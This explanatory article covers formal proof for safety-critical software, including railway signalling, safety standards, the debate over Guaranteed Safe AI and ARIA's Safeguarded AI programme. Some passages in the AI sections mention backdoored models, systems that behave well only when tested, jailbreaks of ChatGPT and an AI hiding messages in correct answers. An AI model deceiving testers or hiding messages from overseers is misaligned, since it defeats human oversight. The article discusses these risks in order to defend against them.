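# Formal proof in safety-critical systems as a near-term goal for verified AI infrastructure

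## What a formal proof about a system shows

A formal proof about a computer system is a mathematical argument that the system has a stated property in every case that the model of the system allows. The argument is detailed enough for a computer to check each step. Formal proof is one of the formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Engineers already use formal methods in parts of railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. These systems are safety-critical, meaning their failure can kill or injure people or cause major damage.

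Some researchers hope to prove that advanced AI systems are themselves safe. A more modest proposal is to extend machine-checked proof to more of the ordinary software and hardware that AI systems will run or attack. Writing proofs has long taken too much labour for this, but AI models have begun to do some of the work. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, writes that their ability improved sharply with the frontier models of late 2025. He had moved from formal methods to testing a decade earlier because proofs did not scale.

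### Counting the cases

Programmers usually gain confidence in a program by running it on sample inputs and checking the results, but there can be too many possible inputs to test them all. A function that takes two 32-bit integers (whole numbers stored in 32 binary digits each) has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, or about 18 quintillion. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years. A thousand computers could do it in seven months, but a third 32-bit input would multiply the count by 4.3 billion. Most programs also carry information over from one call to the next, so exhaustive testing would have to cover sequences of calls as well.

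Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. His example was a circuit at a Dutch university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which, so its users needed all of them to be right.

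Testing remains a very good way to find bugs. Donaldson's group used randomly generated programs to test compilers for OpenCL, a language for graphics processors, and found more than 50 faults, most of them in commercial products. The count matters only when someone wants to claim that no faults remain.

A proof can cover every input without checking each one because it treats the inputs as symbols, just as algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² for every a and b. Dijkstra argued that nobody can convincingly demonstrate a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box, so the proof has to use the program's internal structure.

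### Model, specification and checker

Every formal proof needs a model of the system, a specification and a checker. The model is a mathematical description of what the system can do. It may be the program text itself, with an exact definition of what each statement does, or a simplified description of how two computers exchange messages. The proof covers only what the model includes, so if the model treats memory as perfect, the theorem does not apply to a chip that flips a bit. According to *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015), tools can typically check either complicated specifications on very abstract models or simple specifications on detailed ones.

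A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. An overview of functional safety from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, gives the example of a valve that should open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, to keep a pressure vessel from rupturing (IEC, 2022). An engineer can turn that requirement into a formula about pressure, valve position and time, whereas "the vessel must be safe" is too vague to check. The specification of a single function is a contract, made up of a precondition that must hold when other code calls the function and a postcondition that the function then guarantees.

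The checker is a program that confirms that each step of the argument follows by the rules of logic. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished informal proofs, which are rigorous enough to convince an intelligent, sceptical human, from formal ones, which are detailed and precise enough for a computer to check. In a proof assistant such as Rocq, Isabelle or Lean, a small core program (the kernel) does this checking, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, regards proof writing as one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Donaldson makes the same argument, but adds that no checker can detect a mistake in the specification.

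A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean anything. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026), a survey of tools for a branch of cryptography, traces the trusted base to two sources. One is the target: which parts of the system the prover modelled, which reference specification the prover chose, and how far the model differs from the code that runs. The other is the proof tool, including its kernel, axioms and any unverified solvers.

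*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a project that proved cryptographic code in the programming language Rust correct, with AI agents doing most of the proof work in Lean. According to the paper, the theorems still depend on the Rust compiler and the processor working correctly, on other code respecting the preconditions, and on the Lean specification matching the published standard. They also do not cover side channels, such as the time a computation takes, through which an attacker might learn a secret.

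### A proof of one small function

A program that searches a sorted list by halving uses a function that finds the midpoint of two numbers. The inputs lo and hi are 32-bit integers between 0 and 4,294,967,295. The sign := means "becomes", and the division rounds down.

```
1   d := hi - lo
2   h := d / 2
3   m := lo + h
```

The precondition is lo ≤ hi. The postcondition is lo ≤ m ≤ hi: the result lies between the two inputs.

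Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) gave the rule for such proofs. For a statement to be true of x after the assignment x := f, it must be true of f beforehand. The prover can therefore start from the postcondition and work backwards, replacing each variable with the expression the program assigns to it.

| Point in the program | What must be true there |
|---|---|
| After line 3 | lo ≤ m ≤ hi |
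| Before line 3 | lo ≤ lo + h ≤ hi |
| Before line 2 | lo ≤ lo + d / 2 ≤ hi |
| Before line 1 | lo ≤ lo + (hi − lo) / 2 ≤ hi |

Subtracting lo from each part of the last row gives 0 ≤ (hi − lo) / 2 ≤ hi − lo. By the precondition, hi − lo is zero or positive, so half of it, rounded down, lies between zero and hi − lo. The postcondition therefore holds for all of the about nine quintillion permitted pairs of inputs.

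That algebra used ordinary whole numbers, but a 32-bit machine can represent only a limited range of them. Hoare described three things a computer might do when a result is too large: fail to complete the operation, return the largest number it can represent, or wrap around to zero. The proof must therefore also show that no line overflows. The result of line 1 cannot be negative, because lo ≤ hi. Line 2 never makes a number larger. Line 3 yields at most hi, which already fits in 32 bits.

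The more obvious formula, (lo + hi) / 2, fails this test. When both inputs are 3 billion, their sum wraps around to 1,705,032,704 and the function returns 852,516,352, which is below lo. A prover that modeled integers as unlimited would have accepted this formula as correct.

Even the proved postcondition is fairly weak, since a function that always returned lo would satisfy it. Full functional correctness requires a specification that fixes the right output for every permitted input. Here, m would have to equal the true sum of lo and hi, halved and rounded down. The three lines meet this stronger specification too, because lo + (hi − lo) / 2 and (lo + hi) / 2 are the same number in ordinary arithmetic.

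The absence of runtime errors is at the weak end of the scale. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) gives as examples reading uninitialised data, reaching past the end of an array, and numeric overflow. These errors are much the same in every program, so some tools can look for them without a written contract. The guarantee is useful, but a drug pump whose software has no runtime errors can still deliver the wrong dose.

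### Safety and liveness

Hoare's worked example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The variable r starts at x and q at 0, and while y ≤ r, a loop subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The proof rests on an invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass, in this case x = r + y × q. It holds at the start, and each pass preserves it because r decreases by y while q increases by 1, so it holds after any number of passes. When the loop stops, r is smaller than y, so q is the quotient and r the remainder.

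If y is 0, however, the loop never stops. The theorem is still true, because it covers only what holds if the program finishes, a limit Hoare pointed out. Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee partial correctness and treat termination as a separate property.

Much control software should never finish, so Lamport generalised the pair. A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually does. Lamport (2024) recounts in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that Alpern and Schneider later showed that every correctness property of a program's executions is a combination of the two. A specification with only one of them can admit useless systems. For example, railway signals that stay red for ever satisfy the safety property that no two trains receive permission to enter the same stretch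 of track.

Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The valve eventually opens" is a liveness property, and no finite period of observation can refute it. "The valve opens within 2 seconds" is a safety property, because an observer can identify a violation if the valve is still shut after 2 seconds. For a pressure vessel, the deadline is the better requirement, since a valve that eventually opens may do so after the vessel has burst.

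### Three families of methods

The midpoint argument was a small example of theorem proving, in which the user supplies both the specification and the argument, including loop invariants and intermediate results. The tool either accepts the theorem or reports a step that does not follow. The method can handle unlimited data and arguments as intricate as a person is willing to write. Its drawback is the human effort required. Donaldson cites CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, in which about 6,000 lines of compiler needed about 32,000 lines of proof. Some tools reduce the work by having the user write only contracts, invariants and hints, while an automatic solver looks for the rest of the proof. These solvers can be brittle, and renaming a variable may make a working proof fail.

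Model checking requires less work from the user, who supplies a finite-state model and a property. The tool then explores every state the model can reach. It either confirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to a violation, which engineers find very useful for debugging. However, the tool may never finish, because the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components, a problem known as state explosion. Ten components with ten states each have up to ten billion combinations, and twenty have up to 10²⁰. *Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design* (2021) contrasts model checking with theorem proving, which avoids state explosion but is less automated.

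One common approach, bounded model checking, examines only the first k steps of a run. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes how the tool unrolls the program k times, negates the property, and uses a solver to search for values that make the resulting formula true. Any such values are a counterexample. If there are none, the result covers only those k steps, unless a further argument by induction extends it to all runs.

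Abstract interpretation works directly on the source code and often needs nothing else from the user. The tool replaces exact values with approximations guaranteed to include every real case, for example by recording only the range of each variable. If no value in the range can cause an error, no real run can either. But the range may include values that never occur, and if one of these would cause an error, the tool raises a false alarm. In the midpoint function, an analysis that tracks only the ranges of lo and hi, each from 0 to 4,294,967,295, warns that hi − lo might be negative, because separate ranges cannot express lo ≤ hi. A finer analysis that also tracks comparisons between variables removes this alarm but takes more computation. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), the method can handle large programs in real languages, and the effort moves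 from the user to the designer of the analysis.

When these methods fail, a person gives up, a computer runs out of memory, or somebody has to investigate a warning, but none of these failures produces a false proof. Engineers can therefore combine the families of methods, using one where another stops. Moy and Ledinot report that abstract interpretation proved about 85 percent of a few hundred properties of flight control software at the aircraft maker Dassault-Aviation, and that theorem proving handled the rest.

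### Safety standards and integrity levels

Safety standards set out what evidence a manufacturer should produce for a component. The more harm the component's failure could do, the higher its integrity level and the more evidence it needs. The general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems is IEC 61508, and sectors such as machinery, process plants and nuclear power have their own versions.

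IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, which apply to a safety function such as opening a pressure valve. A level 1 function reduces risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and each further level multiplies both figures by ten, up to 10,000 to 100,000 at level 4. In IEC's example, a level 1 function cuts risk by a factor of 80, so an accident that would kill one person about every 10 years would instead do so about every 800 years.

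Such figures are hard to apply to software. The standard separates random hardware failures, which come from wear, from systematic failures, which include software errors and wrong specifications. A second valve helps when the first one sticks, but a second copy of the same program makes the same mistake on the same input. IEC attributes the idea of integrity levels to the importance of systematic failures.

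Formal proof addresses only some causes of accidents. In a study of 34 control-system incidents cited by the IEC, the primary cause was the specification in 44 percent and design and implementation in 15 percent. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery, but it suggests that proving code against its specification would fail to prevent a large share of accidents unless formalising the specification also improved it.

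The standards are nevertheless becoming more specific about proof. Part 3-2 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024) contains requirements and guidance for using mathematical and logical techniques to establish exact properties of software. The third edition of IEC 61508 refers to that document and clarifies the requirements on formal methods in every phase of the software life cycle. According to IEC, voting on the first part of the new edition closed on 13 November 2026.

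## Proving AI safe, or proving the systems around it

Safety standards require evidence about narrow properties, such as a valve opening in time. Some AI researchers want to prove the much broader claim that an advanced AI system cannot cause a catastrophe, whatever it is trying to do. Critics think such a proof is out of reach for the foreseeable future. But both groups support the more modest goal of using more formally verified software in vehicles, power plants and computer networks.

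### No proof, no action

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) aim to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at any intellectual task, even if the AI is hostile. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. People could therefore let an AI they distrust write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and run the program only if a proof checker accepts the proof.

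Software that comes with a checkable proof of its safety is called proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend it to machines. Chips would not run code that lacked a proof, and devices such as drones and DNA synthesisers would check each action against a formal specification before acting. In their bioterrorism example, a group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. The design software would need a proof that the virus was safe for humans, the synthesiser and the drones would need their own proofs, and the data centre would not have run an uncertified AI. They wrote that AGI built this way "appears to be the only hope" for a guaranteed solution.

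Tegmark and Omohundro considered the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify, so most of the deployed systems would not be neural networks. Instead, AI would discover an algorithm and then rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. They conceded that turning learned knowledge into code might take AGI-level intelligence, in which case the method would become available only after the danger had arrived.

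They also listed easier problems to solve first. It is fairly easy to specify that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, whereas nobody knows how to write "don't drive humanity extinct" as a formula. Flaws keep turning up even in basic tools such as SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. The list also includes cryptocurrency, private messaging and critical infrastructure. As an example of poor security, they cite the code that guarded US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch, which was 00000000 for 15 years. The example also shows a limit of proof, since a lock proved correct would still open for anyone who tried that combination.

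### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A year later, Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in a more careful version of the proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) divides the work into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can inspect, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

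Their case against relying on tests resembles Dijkstra's, but also accounts for adversaries. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. An attacker can give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without the trigger, and a system that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought failures below 0.4 percent per decade.

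The guarantee does not have to be absolute. In simplified form, let M be the set of world models that the evidence allows, and ε the level of risk that society has decided to accept. The verifier must show that

P(violation, according to m) ≤ ε for every m in M.

An ordinary proof corresponds to ε = 0. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept estimates of the bound that would become correct given unlimited computation. This assurance is much weaker, because the estimate may be wrong when somebody relies on it.

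A world model can be inexact and still support a proof. Suppose the inflow to a water tank raises the level by at most 2 cm a minute, and the inlet valve takes at most 3 minutes to close. A controller that starts to close the valve at 94 cm cannot overfill a tank 100 cm deep, because 94 + 2 × 3 = 100. The proof uses only an upper bound on the inflow, not its actual value. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, and abstract interpretation uses the same idea for program variables. If a burst main raises the level by 5 cm a minute, the model is not sound, and the tank can overflow even though the theorem remains true under its assumptions.

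### Dickson's five limitations

Ammann, another of the paper's authors, replied to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), singling out Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson had argued in 2024 that formal verification would not yield strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term, and listed five limitations.

The first is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world is not one. Dickson's example is Perseverance, the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a model-checking tool to rule out errors in the landing computer's logic, but this did not prove that the rover would land safely. A defective transistor or many other faults could still have ended the mission. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of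 the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50 percent to about 40. Dickson therefore expects guarantees only about rough approximations of physical behaviour, over short periods.

Second, the worst threats are too complex to model. Dickson reasons that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, which is far simpler than a human cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Similarly, modeling whether a chatbot's answer will mislead people would require modeling the people who read it.

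Third, even a perfect model needs data about the starting state. Google researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and produced 1.4 petabytes of data that they still had to correct by hand.

The fourth limitation is how much AI can help. Dickson accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs, as it since has, but saw little sign that it would soon supply the models and specifications, which human experts have already spent decades working on. If producing them takes superintelligence, they will come too late to protect anyone from it.

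Finally, someone has to establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. A mathematician can check a theorem anywhere, but a buyer cannot see whether a DNA synthesiser's circuits match the verified design, and the user of an online chatbot cannot see the system at all. Guaranteeing a match would require continuous, intrusive physical inspection, which Dickson doubts AI companies would permit.

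Dickson still expects formal methods to be useful. Vehicles and drones could crash less often by checking proofs about their own approximate models as they move. Tools like the one the Perseverance engineers used could remove bugs from AI systems that may soon run power plants and water treatment works.

### What the replies defend and what they give up

Omohundro answered that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. Engineers have rarely used formal methods, he wrote, but they are about to face much stronger attackers and gain much better mathematical tools. They can also design systems so that a proof is possible, instead of having to verify whatever they already have, much as chip designers follow rules that keep the physics predictable. His stated aim in that exchange was much narrower than proving an AGI safe. He wanted to protect infrastructure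 from AI attack through software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack and hardware that does not leak signals.

Ammann replied to the first and third limitations with the argument from overapproximation. A model that says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate without being exact, and doesn't need a complete record of the starting state. Guarantees can also be temporary. Operators could approve a controller for a short period and hand over to a simpler backup unless the controller passes verification again. A runtime monitor, a simple component that checks a complex one, could trigger the same handover when observations don't match the model. Ammann would use cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to match the proof to the machine. She acknowledges that this moves the trust to the hardware, so Dickson's fifth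 point still applies, though to a lesser extent.

One commenter on Dickson's essay thought it attacked a stronger claim than anyone had made, and objected that it treated Dalrymple and colleagues as if they had repeated Tegmark and Omohundro. The complaint is fair about certainty, because Dickson describes the advocates as mostly promising failure rates of zero, whereas the 2024 definition explicitly allows bounds and estimates.

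Dickson's criticism is less fair about DNA. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro explains that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesiser makes nothing else. An engineer could plausibly prove that, because it concerns only a machine and a list. But the 2023 paper called for proofs that designs were safe for humans, and Dickson took that literally. Ammann defends a middle position, that one could show a virus cannot infect people by checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, without simulating a whole body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she grants that her wider plan for screening DNA is beyond current capabilities.

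Ammann thus defends guaranteed safe AI within a reduced scope. Ammann considers it unsuited to chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended language, and does not offer it as a way to shape an AI's goals. The approach would contain AI systems that are too dangerous to deal with directly but not yet able to discover new physics by computation alone. Even then, an AI might hide a message in a correct answer. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only one possible, so that the AI can only give it or withhold it. A commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work has answers that are unique in this way. Ammann gives electricity grids and supply chains as examples of suitable problems.

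### Verified software and AI safety work

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that about a million developers use, and attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape. He is sympathetic to the field, but in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* he rejects three reasons for expecting proof to make AI safe.

Researchers would struggle to verify an AI model itself. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and a proof that treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact does not apply to the real system. Ammann largely agrees, and says that guaranteed safe AI never depended on verifying the model. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that using a world model only moves the difficulty, because somebody must still show that it matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

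The third idea he criticizes is that society could use AI to write verified tools and do without generally capable AI. He is "broadly a fan" of the verified tools, but argues that machine learning will keep outperforming explicit code at many tasks and that people will keep using it for them. A user can also easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying that action out.

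In a later comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he called the agenda "vaporware" and complained that its advocates point to closed, well-understood systems to argue that it is feasible, but to frontier AI to argue that it is important. He added that better software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda", though it can be part of one. Another commenter replied that a company which builds a well-behaved AI gains little if a hostile state steals a copy, and that no leading laboratory can yet prevent this. That seems right, and it gives verified infrastructure a definite role in AI safety, although protecting a model from theft does not make it behave better.

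### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved in the same direction as the argument. ARIA set it up under David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's first author. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's revised thesis, describes the original plan. The programme was meant to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through verified "gatekeepers". One strand would build modelling and proof tools, another would spend £18 million on machine learning, and a third would apply the results. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine UK teams joined the applications strand.

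ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million went to the tools. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections have moved from dedicated wires to the internet.

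According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA then changed the applications strand, cancelling a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turning to cybersecurity. It let the first-round projects finish. ARIA's reason was that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. This matters because a gatekeeper restrains only those who agree to use it. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

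Some of the earlier ambition remains. ARIA's list of funded *Safeguarded AI* projects includes 22 on theory, many of them on mathematical languages for describing uncertain physical systems. The newest funding is for more practical work. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million in May 2026 for security components with machine-checked proofs, and the agency has since committed £22 million to eight projects. These range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page still invites applications, which the agency reviews every quarter.

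### The modest goal as claims that could fail

ARIA's call comes closest to stating the modest goal in a testable form. Each team declares a component, a specification and a threat model, which sets out what an attacker can do. The team then has six weeks to build the component and prove that it meets the specification. An independent red team that has watched the work throughout spends the next week trying to break the component, followed by a week of review before the next cycle. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can check them.

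One of ARIA's sample targets is SSH, the tool Tegmark and Omohundro named three years earlier. The attacker may send the server any bytes without logging in, and the proof must show that none of them gives access or puts the server into an undefined state.

| Claim | What would count against it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Small teams with AI agents can prove the main security properties of production software, such as login servers and isolation layers | The teams finish only toy versions, or prove properties too weak to matter | End of November 2027 |
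| An attacker within the threat model cannot make a proved component violate its specification | The red team does it | Every eight-week cycle until then |
| Operators put the components to use | They remain research prototypes | ARIA may reassign commercial rights if a team takes no steps towards use within 12 months of finishing |
| The same methods reach control software for transport, medical devices, power and water | The proofs stay too costly, or regulators give no credit for them | None |

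The first claim depends on how much labour proofs take. Proving the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years, or about 340 lines per person-year. ARIA expects teams of two to four people. At the seL4 rate, four people would prove about 160 lines in six weeks. To prove a 5,000-line component in that time, they would have to work about thirty times faster. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting applications, Ammann concedes that formal methods have so far remained a tool for specialists.

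The last row matters most for safety-critical systems and is the least settled. Ammann's thesis lists medical-device controllers, industrial process control and water operations among possible later targets. But the programme ends in 2027, and she leaves open whether there will be another call for applications.

Even complete success would leave most AI risks unchanged. ARIA's call excludes attacks that work by deceiving staff, exploiting bad configuration, corrupting suppliers or measuring a chip's physical emissions. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30 to 40 percent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. A proved login server would also admit anyone with valid credentials, including an AI agent whose owner has given it too much authority. If the agent then ordered a pump to run dry, the proofs about the server would still hold. Proved infrastructure also would not stop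 a chatbot from misleading its users, or somebody from running an open model on their own hardware.

A commenter in the exchange with Omohundro argued that a programmer might prove that a program resists every attack in a specification, but that proving it never harms anything else would also require ruling out cases such as a series of innocent-looking requests triggering an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. The programmer would need a specification of that server and of every other system the program might reach.

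## Railways, nuclear plants and processors: where proof is already used

Railway signalling avoids much of that difficulty. An operator can list nearly everything that connects to the equipment, and the main rule is easy to state: two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track. Since the 1990s, engineers have been proving that train-control software follows rules like this. Nuclear engineers and chip designers began using proof in the same decade, for different reasons.

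### Line 14 of the Paris Métro

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 without drivers, so its emergency brake depends on software. RATP, which runs the Métro, had backed the B method, a formal method from the late 1980s. Engineers using B write the specification and the program in one mathematical notation and prove that the program matches the specification. In *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software*, Valancogne (2012) attributes rail's adoption of B to a difficult experience with SACEM, an earlier driver-assistance system on a Paris suburban line, and to heavy investment by RATP, SNCF (the national railway) and INRETS (a research institute).

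A project that uses the B method starts from an abstract model and refines it in steps until it is concrete enough to translate into code. Suppose a trackside controller must decide whether to admit a train to section s of a line with n sections.

| Level | Record of occupied sections | Rule for admitting a train to s |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model | A set, occ | May admit only if s is not in occ; may always refuse |
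| Refinement | The same set | Admits exactly when s is not in occ |
| Implementation | A list a of n true/false values | Admits exactly when a[s] is false |

The abstract model would allow a controller that refused every train, and the first step removes that freedom. The second step replaces the set occ with an array a, which a computer can store. To justify this, the engineer states that a[i] is true exactly when i is in occ. If the code admits a train because a[s] is false, then s is not in occ, so the refinement from the first step would have admitted the train too.

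The correspondence must also hold after every change. When a train enters section s, the model adds s to occ and the code sets a[s] to true, so the two still match. If a programmer wrote a[s + 1] by mistake, the resulting theorem would be impossible to prove. Atelier B, the tool that supports the method, automatically generates these small theorems, called proof obligations. The last level uses a restricted form of B without sets or quantifiers (Leuschel, 2024, *Programming in B*), and a translator turns it into an ordinary programming language.

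Line 14 needed more than 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, break down the work for a typical onboard controller of about the same size. Its B models generated 23,000 proof obligations. The tool proved 83 percent of them automatically, and engineers had to guide the proofs of the other 3,900 or so. The engineers also gave the prover about 3,000 extra mathematical rules, which had to be proved too because one false rule could lead the prover to accept a false theorem. Programmers wrote another 110,000 lines by hand, outside B, for functions that do not affect safety.

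The line 14 team skipped unit tests, which check one module at a time, because the proofs already covered each module. It kept the functional, integration and on-site tests. Lecomte and colleagues report that these tests found no bugs in the proved software, and that none had appeared in service by 2020. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) describes the software as still safe and reliable after more than 25 years.

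CLEARSY sells Atelier B and employs Lecomte and his co-authors, so this record comes from an interested party. It also quotes a customer, Claude Hennebert of RATP, who wrote in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". His claim is slightly weaker than saying the software had no bugs.

### Reusing the proof, and checking the data

Siemens has since adapted the line 14 product for many other metros, including Paris line 4. Alstom, its main competitor, also uses B. By 2020 its Urbalis 400 system ran on more than 100 metros with 1,250 km of line, about a quarter of the market for radio-based train control. Both companies reuse old B models wherever they can, which spreads the cost of the proof over many customers.

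The cost of proof is still considerable. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) describes a controller with about 500,000 lines of B and 160,000 proof obligations, where proof took up a substantial part of the development budget. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a survey that argues for wider use of formal verification, cites a European study that projected the benefits of formal methods in one railway case at 5.05 times the costs.

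Each new line also needs its own data, such as the positions of signals and the slope of the track. Even a proved program can brake too late if someone enters the wrong slope. In the early 2000s, people checked about 100,000 items of data against 1,000 rules by hand. This usually took more than six months, and the data kept changing meanwhile. Engineers now write the rules in B's notation, and a tool then checks all the data in minutes. One such rule is that every signal in an interlocking's territory must appear in that interlocking's list of signals.

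Lecomte and colleagues consider this technique easier to sell than proved software because it makes an existing task far faster without changing the development process. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) applies it to trackside data for the European Train Control System and sets out a plan for adding language models.

Even with proved software and correct data, a railway's safety also depends on the trains, the track equipment and the staff's procedures. In 2012, engineers formalised this wider safety argument for New York's subway line 7 in Event-B, an extension of B for systems. They wrote separate models, each a page or two long, so that non-experts could read them. A single model of everything would have been very large and would still have lacked the detail to establish whether the line was safe. Paris has adopted the approach for its new automatic lines.

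### Two trains at a junction

An interlocking is the logic that controls signals and points (track switches) so that trains do not receive conflicting routes. Suppose two tracks merge into one, with a signal on each track before the junction. Both routes use the section beyond the junction, so the two signals must never be green at the same time.

Let r1 and r2 be true when the signaller has requested a route for train 1 or train 2, let free be true when the shared section is empty, and let g1 and g2 be true when the corresponding signal is green. The controller recalculates both signals many times a second from their previous values:

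```
new g1 = r1 and free and not g2
new g2 = r2 and free and not g1
```

A tester who requests one route and then the other will see the second signal stay red, as it should. But if both requests arrive in the same cycle, each equation finds the other signal still red, and both turn green. A model checker finds this case easily, since five true/false variables have only 32 combinations. The repair is to make the second equation use the new value of g1:

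```
new g2 = r2 and free and not (new g1)
```

If the new g1 is true, the new g2 must be false. That short argument covers every combination of requests and track conditions.

The trains can still collide if the signaller cancels the first request just after signal 1 turns green. Signal 1 returns to red and signal 2 can turn green in the same cycle, although train 1 may already be moving too fast to stop. The theorem still holds because the two signals are never green together. Real interlockings deal with this by keeping the first route locked for a time after a cancellation, and the specification has to include that rule.

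A large station has far more routes than this, and writing the formulas for each one by hand would be error-prone. *Why does it fail?* (2026) describes a method in which engineers state the safety condition once for any layout, in terms of track sections, signals and routes. They then add a description of the particular station and a model of its interlocking, which completes the problem for the prover.

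### What the railway standard recommends

The current European standard for railway software is CENELEC's *EN 50716* (2023). According to its Slovak edition, it replaces EN 50128 on 30 October 2026. The standard has a "basic integrity" grade below the four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Technique | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of components | Recommended | Highly recommended |
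| Formal methods for modelling | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof that data are correct | No recommendation | Highly recommended |
| Running components on test cases | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| AI and machine learning in the software architecture | Not recommended | Not recommended |

A supplier can reach the highest safety level for railway software without formal proof, so *Software is infrastructure* overstates the case when it describes formal methods as enshrined in railway standards. A supplier that omits a highly recommended technique normally has to explain why. But for components at SIL 3 and 4, the standard lists two approved combinations of techniques, and an assessor must accept either. One consists of formal proof, testing and a measure of how much code the tests cover. The other replaces the proof with static analysis, which examines the code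 without running it.

The modelling entry also gives formal methods less support than its grade suggests. The new standard highly recommends them at all four SILs, whereas the earlier standards did so only at SIL 3 and 4, according to the software company MathWorks. But nine other modelling techniques, including data flow diagrams, have the same grade, and a supplier has to choose only one of the ten. In an annex, CENELEC concedes that formal analysis of every possible state is rare in practice outside the critical components of safety-critical systems.

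Proof also doesn't exempt a supplier from testing. The supplier may reach the required code coverage during later integration tests, which leaves some room to replace unit tests, as the line 14 team did. The entry on AI is unlikely to change soon. A draft amendment, EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), would add guidance on AI without changing the recommendations.

### Reactor protection software

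The most thorough nuclear example is at Darlington in Ontario, where computers shut down the reactor if its temperature, pressure or other readings become dangerous. A separate computer runs the reactor day to day, which keeps the safety software relatively simple. The plant has two shutdown systems, which different teams built with different hardware and programming languages.

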